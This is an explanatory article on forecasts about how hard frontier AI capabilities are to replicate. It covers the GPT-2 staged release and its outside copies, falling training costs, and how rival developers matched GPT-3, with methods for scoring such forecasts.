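# The Track Record of Predictions About How Hard Frontier AI Capabilities Are to Replicate

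## What does it mean to replicate a frontier AI capability, and how can a forecast of it be scored?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Replicating one, in the broad sense, means obtaining a model of about equal capability by any means, including training, downloading or stealing it. Since 2019, when the American company OpenAI initially withheld its text generator GPT-2, developers, analysts and forecasters have predicted how long replication takes, what it costs and who can do it. These predictions matter to investors because a company's lead is worth less if rivals can soon catch up, and to governments because a lead gives them time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argued that society's defences against a harmful capability depend on how much time passes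 between a leading developer discovering it and malicious or irresponsible users gaining access to it.

### Why training costs so much more than use

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network predicts badly. The finished weights are a large file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

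According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. GPT-3 took a few times 10^23 operations, and three years later GPT-4 became the first model to pass 10^25.

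Training a model takes far more electricity than using it once. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that training GPT-3 consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, reports that the trained model could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the energy used for training would have been enough to write about 320 million pages. Newer reasoning models use more energy per answer because they write out long intermediate steps first, but one answer still takes a tiny fraction of the energy of a training run.

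### Five routes to a matching model

Most of the vocabulary for how models spread comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier listed four mechanisms. Open publication means the makers release a model or allow its release. Replication, which Cottier defined narrowly, means training a model with an identical architecture from random weights and scoring within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Incremental research means making a small change to a known method and getting a comparable or better result. Multiple discovery means two actors reach the same result independently. Cottier set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far.

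A slightly different list of routes works better for judging forecasts. Incremental research and multiple discovery can share a heading because both leave a second developer with its own equivalent model. Theft and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) need separate headings because each avoids a barrier that the other routes have to overcome.

| Route | What the follower needs | What it can do without |
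|---|---|---|
| Strict replication: retraining the same design from scratch | Money and chips for a full run, engineers with experience at that scale, similar data, published details of the design | The original weights |
| Independent development of an equivalent | Money, chips, engineers and data, plus a budget for experiments | The original's design details |
| Open release | Chips to run the model and someone able to set it up | Training budget, training data |
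| Leak or theft | An insider, a break-in or a copy that somebody else has posted; then chips to run it | Training budget, training data, permission |
| Distillation | Access to the stronger model's outputs, a base model to train, some compute | The original's weights and data, and part of the experimentation |

Strict replication is the clearest test but happens least often, because a developer who can afford to retrain an old design can usually afford to improve on it, and will. Strict replication also depends on what the first developer published. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders could not have rebuilt GPT-4 exactly, whatever their budget, so a forecast that nobody would do so was very safe and told people very little.

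By contrast, a single well-funded developer can remove the training barrier for everybody at once by openly releasing a model's weights. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), open-weight models, which anyone can download, have consistently trailed the best closed models, which the public can reach only through an interface the developer controls. Renting access to a closed model doesn't count as replication, because the developer can still monitor customers, charge them for use or cut them off. The developer can't do any of this to people running downloaded weights, and it can't recall the weights.

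Distillation needs a teacher model, so it cannot by itself push past the best existing model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. In practice, a developer may combine several routes, starting from somebody else's open weights, adding distilled data and then applying ideas from published papers.

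A forecast's score depends heavily on how people obtain the capability. Suppose an analyst predicts that only five companies will be able to train a model of a given level before 2027, and in 2025 one of the five publishes its model's weights. Thousands of people now have the model. The analyst was right about training, but badly wrong if the forecast was meant to predict who would have the capability.

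### Cost, lag and the number of actors

People who call a model "easy to replicate" may mean that replicating it is cheap, that it will happen soon, or that many groups could do it. Cottier's study estimated these three quantities separately.

Cost causes the most trouble, because there are several legitimate ways to calculate it for a single model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure is a final-run cost, which covers the compute for the one run that produced the model, rather than the cost of the whole project.

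*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, which is the barrier for a new entrant that has no chips and cannot rent them. Across the four models the paper examined closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of total development cost, including shares in the company.

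Developing a model also takes compute for experiments. Cottier and colleagues took the compute for developing a model, including failed attempts, to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a much wider gap. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. The two results mostly measure different things. The first counts the operations used to develop one model. The second counts the dollars a company spends on all its research compute, including basic research and models it never released, so it is closer to the cost of running a laboratory that can produce such models.

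They also suggest why followers might spend less than the leader. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu caution that MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and that three companies are too few to settle it.

Lag is the time between the first model to reach some level and a later model, of a stated kind, that reaches the same level. For the same capability, the lag can differ greatly depending on whether the later model is the next closed rival, the first open-weight model or a model that runs on a home computer. It also depends on the starting date. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, so a lag counted from publication understates the real lead. A long lag may also only mean that nobody was trying to replicate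 the capability.

Which actors can replicate a capability, and how many, depends on skill as well as money. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, whereas with about $10 million, roughly four experienced people would be enough. Skill can partly substitute for money, so a cost forecast is of little use for judging who could replicate a model unless it specifies the skill it assumes.

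### Matching an old model and keeping up with new ones

"Catching up" can also mean either matching what a particular past model could do (fixed-capability replication) or staying level with a moving frontier (keeping up). The same technical progress drives both. When chips and methods improve, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders too (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described this pattern for training data, and Pilz and colleagues extended it to spending on compute.

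In an invented case, a leading laboratory spends $90 million on a training run in year 0 and doubles its spending every year. Progress cuts the cost of reaching any given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A follower has a fixed budget of $10 million a year.

| Year | Leader's new run | Cost of matching the year-0 model | Follower's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 million | $90 million | $10 million |
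| 1 | $180 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $360 million | $10 million | $10 million |

In year 2, the follower matches the year-0 model for a ninth of the original price. Over the same two years, its budget falls relative to the leader's, from a ninth to a thirty-sixth. Its lag also grows, because it can afford to match the leader's year-1 model about 2.6 years after that model appears, but the year-2 model only after about 3.3 years. A forecast that replication would get cheaper and a forecast that the follower would fall further behind would both be right.

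Real figures show both tendencies. On access, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available in less than a year. On spending, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Which tendency is stronger depends partly on factors the invented case leaves out. A follower who can download weights need not wait for training to get cheaper. Followers also close the gap where extra performance stops being useful, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits.

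### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast with a number and a date is the easiest to score, because it can be compared directly with the outcome. For a lag, the error can be given in months. For a cost, a ratio is fairer, since forecasting $10 million when the actual cost is $5 million is the same size of error as forecasting $100 million when it is $50 million. A range given with 90% confidence can be scored by whether it contains the outcome, and over many such ranges, about nine in ten should.

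For a probability the standard tool is the Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. Call the stated probability *p*, and let the outcome *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01; if it did not happen, 0.81. Saying 50% every time earns a constant 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared error for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

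Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so announcing a probability above or below *q* worsens the expected score. A single score proves little, because someone who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten.

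Verbal forecasts are harder to score, and most public statements about replication are verbal. The workable rule is to score only the part that could have turned out false. If an executive says that rivals will struggle to catch up and that none will match the company's model within two years, only the second claim can be tested, and only once "match" is defined. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives a 1964 example that is untestable because "reliable" is undefined: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A loosely worded forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result.

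Muehlhauser studied forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Replication forecasts mostly cover months or a few years, which makes them easier to learn from, but they share several of the same problems. They usually lack stated degrees of confidence and a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend. Without a baseline, a string of correct forecasts may only show that the questions were easy.

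Selection bias is probably worse in this field than in most. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list accurate forecasts, while sceptics list badly wrong ones. People tend to remember a confident claim that nobody could copy a model if somebody then copied it, and to forget a dull forecast that came true. A success rate drawn from famous quotations is therefore close to worthless. Sets of forecasts recorded in advance, with probabilities, deserve far more weight.

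Many of the forecasters also had a financial interest in their forecasts being believed. A company that charges for access to a closed model gains if customers and investors think the model is hard to copy, and a challenger gains if it seems able to copy the model cheaply and quickly. These forecasters may still be right, and they often know things that outsiders do not. But they lose little when a public forecast fails, and they often control the information needed to check it, such as the actual cost of a training run.

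Benchmarks also introduce bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many common tests are out of date, cover a narrow range of tasks or suffer from contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. Followers benefit most from these flaws because they know which scores they have to match and can tune for those tests while remaining weaker at work that nobody measures. The measured lag is then too short, and forecasts of rapid replication look more accurate than they are. Tests written after the follower finished training partly correct this, as do trials on real work.

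## Was GPT-2 as hard to reproduce as OpenAI assumed in 2019?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages, or to impersonate others online. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

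### What OpenAI expected

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it acknowledged that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It expected its release strategy to limit "the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and to give the AI community more time to discuss the implications.

This forecast was about other groups' choices as much as their skill. Without the weights, a group that wanted a public GPT-2 had to rebuild the dataset, find the computing power, get the training right and then publish against OpenAI's stated wishes. OpenAI expected some groups to drop out along the way, but it didn't say how many or give a probability or a date. The announcement mentions only one period, the six months after which OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again, and it would be unfair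 to score that as a predicted lag.

In May, OpenAI settled on a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the biggest ones privately with research partners. It released the second-smallest model partly because it believed many actors could already train something similar. From then on, OpenAI used its estimate of what others could build to decide what to release.

The table lists the models that became public during 2019. OpenAI later corrected its weight counts, so the smallest model is listed here with 124 million weights rather than the 117 million given in early accounts. The last column gives a credibility score out of 10 from a Cornell University survey of people who read the models' text.

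| Date in 2019 | Newly public model | Weights | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2, smallest | 124 million | – |
| May | GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | GPT-2, large | 774 million | 6.72 |
| Late August | OpenGPT-2, a copy by outsiders | 1.5 billion | – |
| November | GPT-2, full | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

### The copies that stayed private

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size model. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the original. Several developers openly limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, decided not to release a large GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a similar text generator, and at first released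 only the smaller versions. The start-up AI21 Labs released its generator only at a size that was already public.

The count of replications comes from OpenAI's private conversations, and the company didn't say what it counted as a replication, so the evidence for its expectation is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI said the conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems. Companies often keep such systems private for ordinary commercial reasons, so some of these groups might have published nothing even if OpenAI had never raised a concern.

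Connor Leahy, a student, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on computing power that Google gave researchers for free. Leahy put about 200 hours and €600–800 into the dataset, tests and experiments, and publicly announced a plan to release the model on 1 July, but then decided against it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong named after Leahy's own essay, recounts that Leahy talked with OpenAI staff for an hour and remained unconvinced. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, changed Leahy's mind about the release. Leahy still stood by most of the original arguments, but concluded that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

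By then, Leahy's copy had also turned out to be weaker than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He gave up nothing and protected nobody by withholding it, so his decision is poor evidence that people would hold back a copy that worked. His attempt is better evidence about how technically hard GPT-2 was to reproduce, since he had the right number of weights and enough free hardware but still fell far short of its capability.

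### How two graduates rebuilt the model

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, reproduced GPT-2 later that summer. According to *OpenGPT-2*, neither had worked on language models before. They modified Grover's code to match GPT-2's training objective but left its hyperparameters, the settings that control how training proceeds, almost unchanged. A newcomer can easily waste a large run by choosing these settings badly, but the Grover team had already found ones that worked at this scale.

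The data took more work to reconstruct, because OpenAI had described its dataset only in outline, as pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval. Gokaslan and Cohen collected such links from a public archive of Reddit, downloaded the pages and extracted the text. They discarded pages in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. They could not find out whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they failed to reach GPT-2's developers for details.

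They estimated that the computing time for the final run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it free.

Their evidence that the copy worked was "similar perplexities over most datasets". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. GPT-2 scored 18.34 on one set of Wikipedia articles, about the same as if it had given every correct word a probability of 1 in 18.

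Similar perplexity is decent evidence that two models have learned about equally well from similar text. It doesn't show whether the copy can write articles that people find as believable as GPT-2's, which was the ability OpenAI worried about. "Similar" and "most" are also looser than Cottier's standard of scores within 2% on the same benchmarks. A copy can match the original on one test but not on another. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on the Brown pair's dataset. The copy matched the original on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, but not on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, or in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

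Gokaslan and Cohen showed that prior experience with language models was unnecessary for replicating GPT-2 once somebody else had published a working recipe. Their broader conclusion, that an "overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2", goes too far. They had free hardware, working code from a leading laboratory and two co-authors at Brown, and Leahy's failure shows that hardware and effort alone were not enough.

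### How well the forecast did

OpenAI was right that others had the technical ability to reproduce GPT-2, and if anything it overestimated what this took. It wrote of a limited set of "organizations", but two newcomers reproduced the model six months later. Gokaslan and his co-authors said OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate and requiring specialised knowledge. OpenAI had not claimed this in February, but its strategy would have been pointless if copying had been trivial, so the replication weakened the case for it.

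The forecast of restraint held for about six months and then failed because of a single team. Restraint usually fails this way when each holder of a capability can release it alone. For illustration, if every group with a copy independently had a 10% chance of publishing it in any half-year, the chance that nobody published in that time would be 0.9⁶, or 53%, with six groups. With twenty groups it would be 12%, even though each group was no more reckless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI wrote that its strategy would limit the "initial" set of publishers, wording that allowed for this problem.

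The public got a full-size model a little over six months later than if OpenAI had released everything in February. Well-funded groups waited less, since several had their own copies by August. OpenAI's continued withholding after OpenGPT-2 achieved almost nothing. OpenAI announced the full model in November in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, where it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

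If the danger was believable fake text, the credibility scores suggest that most of it came with the large model, which OpenAI itself released in August, before the Brown copy appeared. The score rose by 0.65 points from the medium to the large model, but by only 0.19 from the large to the full model.

### Pointless delay or useful trial?

According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers called OpenAI's claims of danger overblown or disingenuous from the start, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient, an AI magazine, published both an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model and an essay, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defending the decision to withhold it.

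Cohen, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), complained that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text that such models had written. OpenAI's later findings partly support this. Its own detectors became more accurate when it trained them on text from larger models, and it said it was releasing the full model to help with detection. But detection researchers already had text to work with, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the largest.

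The defence of the delay depends on what people did with the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's partners did produce results. In one group of readers in the Cornell study, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could be because the danger was small or because staged release worked.

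Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Her assessment seems about right. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release on similar grounds, saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

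*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release, but it also described how the approach went wrong for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Stability AI, which made the model, planned to offer access through its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. GPT-2's slower schedule depended on nobody who had the full model leaking it.

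OpenAI withheld its dataset, and the public replacement made later replications easier, which OpenAI presumably did not want. Gokaslan and Cohen published their reconstruction as OpenWebText, and other developers, including Facebook, trained models on it. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February 2023. Gokaslan believed the dataset had become a standard because OpenAI never released its own.

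### From $43,000 to less than $100

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, has since used GPT-2 as a benchmark for training costs. He estimates that the original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. His inputs come from a Reddit thread and a model description on Hugging Face rather than from OpenAI's accounts, but the Brown team's $50,000 is close enough to make his estimate believable.

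| Date | Run | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3, 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100, about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100, 2.02 hours | about $48 |

Karpathy wrote both programs, llm.c and nanochat, and published the code. The figures for October 2025 and March 2026 are the training time multiplied by about $24 an hour, the rent that Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy calculated that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The decline was uneven, with a drop of about ninefold on the same type of machine between July 2024 and January 2026. Cheaper rent explains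 little of that drop, which came mostly from running the chips more efficiently and from better training methods and data.

Other people have reproduced the result. *nanochat-jax*, a version for Google's chips, beat GPT-2's score for $60.80, using discounted computing time that the provider can interrupt. The record time has also kept falling, and *Train your own ChatGPT*, a guide by the software vendor Apidog, lists a later run of 1.65 hours.

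How much these prices mean depends on the test used to compare the new models with GPT-2. A summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) notes Karpathy's warning that the llm.c evaluations were not comprehensive. The January 2026 run had to beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. CORE is much broader than a single test, but a model can beat GPT-2's average and still do worse on some tasks. Karpathy also used a different design and trained on web pages selected for educational value, which may help more with exam-like questions than with the news stories and fiction that made GPT-2 famous. In March 2026, changing only the dataset cut the training time by about a quarter.

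The $73 run therefore matched GPT-2's capability on one broad test, which is far from a strict replication. The price also covers only the final training run. It excludes the cost of the years of published research behind the recipe, and nobody had that research in 2019.

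## What did it take to match GPT-3, and how have the forecasts made in 2022 fared?

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, which made it harder to engineer and more expensive to train. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on one chip. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and the Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used for training held at most 32 gigabytes each, so engineers had to split the model across many chips and coordinate them. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Customers could use the model only through an API, a paid interface to OpenAI's servers.

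Ben Cottier's December 2022 study for Rethink Priorities is the most thorough account of how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed every similar model found in searches up to 1 September 2022. He also consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. A model counted as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text in the same way, used all its weights for every prediction and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Thirteen models qualified, including GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that all the publicly known ones came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships with such companies.

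Cottier warned that many of the estimates could be very wrong and that the conclusions rest on a few models of one kind. Most of the research took place between April and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Who caught up, and when

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model within seven months. It trained Gopher in November and December 2020, and Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 tasks, 81% of those compared. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021.

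The seven months run from the publication of the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training. The lag was 19 months between the two publications and about 14 months between the ends of the two training runs, based on Cottier's best guess that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. A forecast of a one-year lag would have been too long, too short or nearly right, depending on which dates it used.

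Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, and had lacked only the insight that scaling up would work so well. Google published a clearly better model, PaLM, in April 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but that building such a model might not have been a priority. Part of Google's lag therefore reflects its level of interest in large language models and is weak evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to match.

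Researchers outside these companies waited longer for a model they could download. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built as a copy of GPT-3. Meta shared the full model with applicants it approved, for non-commercial research. By late July, it had received more than 4,500 requests and given 668 organisations access, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). That summer, BigScience, an open research workshop started by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, which anybody could download. BigScience built it using about €3 million of computing time from French state agencies.

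OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard for a replication, with an average accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on 14 benchmarks. People who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note to the study accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also wrote in a discussion of the study that he probably wouldn't count OPT as a successful replication if he were starting again.

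The often-quoted lag of two years before an openly shared model matched GPT-3 is therefore probably too short. GLM-130B, which China's Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, is a better candidate than OPT for the first match. It beat GPT-3 by between one and nine percentage points on three tests, though its developers chose which tests to highlight. Meta's LLaMA-13B, from February 2023, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Both developers initially gave the weights only to approved applicants. If these models are used instead of OPT, the lag is roughly 27 to 33 months.

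### What the copy cost

The table gives Cottier's central estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

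The whole-project figures in the second row are less certain than they look. They are mostly the first-row figures multiplied by an assumed ratio, since Cottier took a project's total compute to cost about three times as much as its final run, with a range of two to five. Cottier based that assumption on one expert's opinion and intuition.

Better hardware explains most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which rented for about the same price as V100s but had a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion. Meta also reported using 47% of that peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the two improvements give a factor of about 5.6. This estimate is rough because, as Cottier pointed out, developers may measure the share of peak speed used in different ways. Using the cost of a copy that performs worse than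 the original also overstates the fall in the cost of matching it.

Cottier used a simple formula to work out how far skill can replace money:

*B* = *K* × *Q* × *c* × *D* ÷ *U*

Here *B* is the total compute bill, *Q* is the number of operations in the final run and *c* is the list price per operation of renting chips, assuming they run at peak speed. *U* is the fraction of peak speed the team achieves. *D* is the fraction of the list price the team pays, which is lower if it owns its chips. *K* is the project's total compute, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the compute for the final run.

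For GPT-3 at 2022 prices, *Q* × *c* is about $816,000. A top laboratory that ran its chips at half of peak speed (*U* = 0.5), owned them (*D* = 0.3) and needed no more compute for experiments than for the final run (*K* = 2) would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team that ran its chips at 30% of peak speed (*U* = 0.3), rented them for a year at a time (*D* = 0.63) and needed *K* = 5 would pay about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier used this reasoning to estimate who could replicate GPT-3 with $2 million and with $10 million.

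### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights

Connor Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had fallen short in 2019, later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that originally aimed to replicate GPT-3 and give it away. VentureBeat reported that the group hoped to release the code and weights for a similar model "as soon as August" 2021. Its closest attempt, GPT-NeoX-20B, was released in February 2022 with about a ninth of GPT-3's weights and performed significantly worse.

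Cottier's explanation is a shortage of compute. EleutherAI had no money for it, and Google's free programme, which had been enough for the GPT-2 copies, was too small for GPT-3. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then lent the group Nvidia chips because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what training a large model requires. The loan covered a final run with between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's compute, depending on which of Cottier's two estimates is right.

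The group couldn't afford to search for good hyperparameters at this size, so it based its choices on the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that this saved about a month. He also estimates that the lack of published training code delayed the group by two months, and the lack of data and data-processing code by four weeks.

Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that EleutherAI "probably could have" replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Cottier was sceptical, and after reading a draft of the study Black put the chance at roughly 40–50%. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, agreed that the group was short of compute but also stressed its experience. It had already trained several models with between 1 and 6 billion weights, and it still "probably got a bit lucky" with a run it had barely tested. Luck would have been less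 likely to suffice for a model nine times larger. A lack of compute stopped EleutherAI at 20 billion weights, but even the people who did the work were unsure that more chips alone would have got them to 175 billion.

### Publicity and free software

According to Rethink Priorities, followers were held back most by a shortage of compute, then by a shortage of expertise. Data mattered much less. Cottier estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of what an average project of this kind spent on compute.

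Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that sped followers up, ahead of donated compute and free software. OpenAI had tried to avoid hype by discussing GPT-3's weaknesses in the paper, but interest surged once people with API access began posting impressive results on Twitter. Someone who has seen that a method works can justify spending millions on it, even without knowing every detail, and a developer can't easily sell a product while hiding that it works.

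The most important free software was Megatron-LM. Nvidia wrote it for a GPT-2-style model in 2019, and by April 2021 had extended it to split much larger models across thousands of chips. OpenAI had kept its equivalent software private. The teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 all used Megatron-LM. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown graduates who had rebuilt GPT-2, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2.

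Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups publish software, datasets and smaller models that fill the gaps left by the leader's secrecy. EleutherAI, for example, failed to replicate GPT-3, but the Pile, a dataset it had built for its own models, made it easier for Meta, a richer company, to try. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have built a model like GPT-3 six months later than they did, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier also estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 had brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with the same interval. Nobody can confirm or refute these estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not published. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the laboratory had begun scaling up language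 models soon after October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

A related estimate relied heavily on judgement. Cottier calculated that GPT-3 had appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, using a weighted average of three methods. Extrapolating the average trend in training compute gave about 25 months, allowing for models well above the trend gave 2, and a remark by one researcher suggested 12. Cottier weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20% respectively. Somebody who trusted the first method most would have reached a much higher figure.

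### A GPT-3 equivalent for a third of the compute

In March 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published a formula for how well a language model predicts text, given its size and the amount of text it trains on. Cottier used it to calculate the cheapest way of matching GPT-3:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's average prediction error. *N* is the number of weights, and *D* here is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove.

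GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The term for weights is therefore 0.061 and the term for tokens is 0.251, so the loss is about 2.00. Four-fifths of the avoidable error comes from too little text, which suggests that OpenAI made the model too large for its data.

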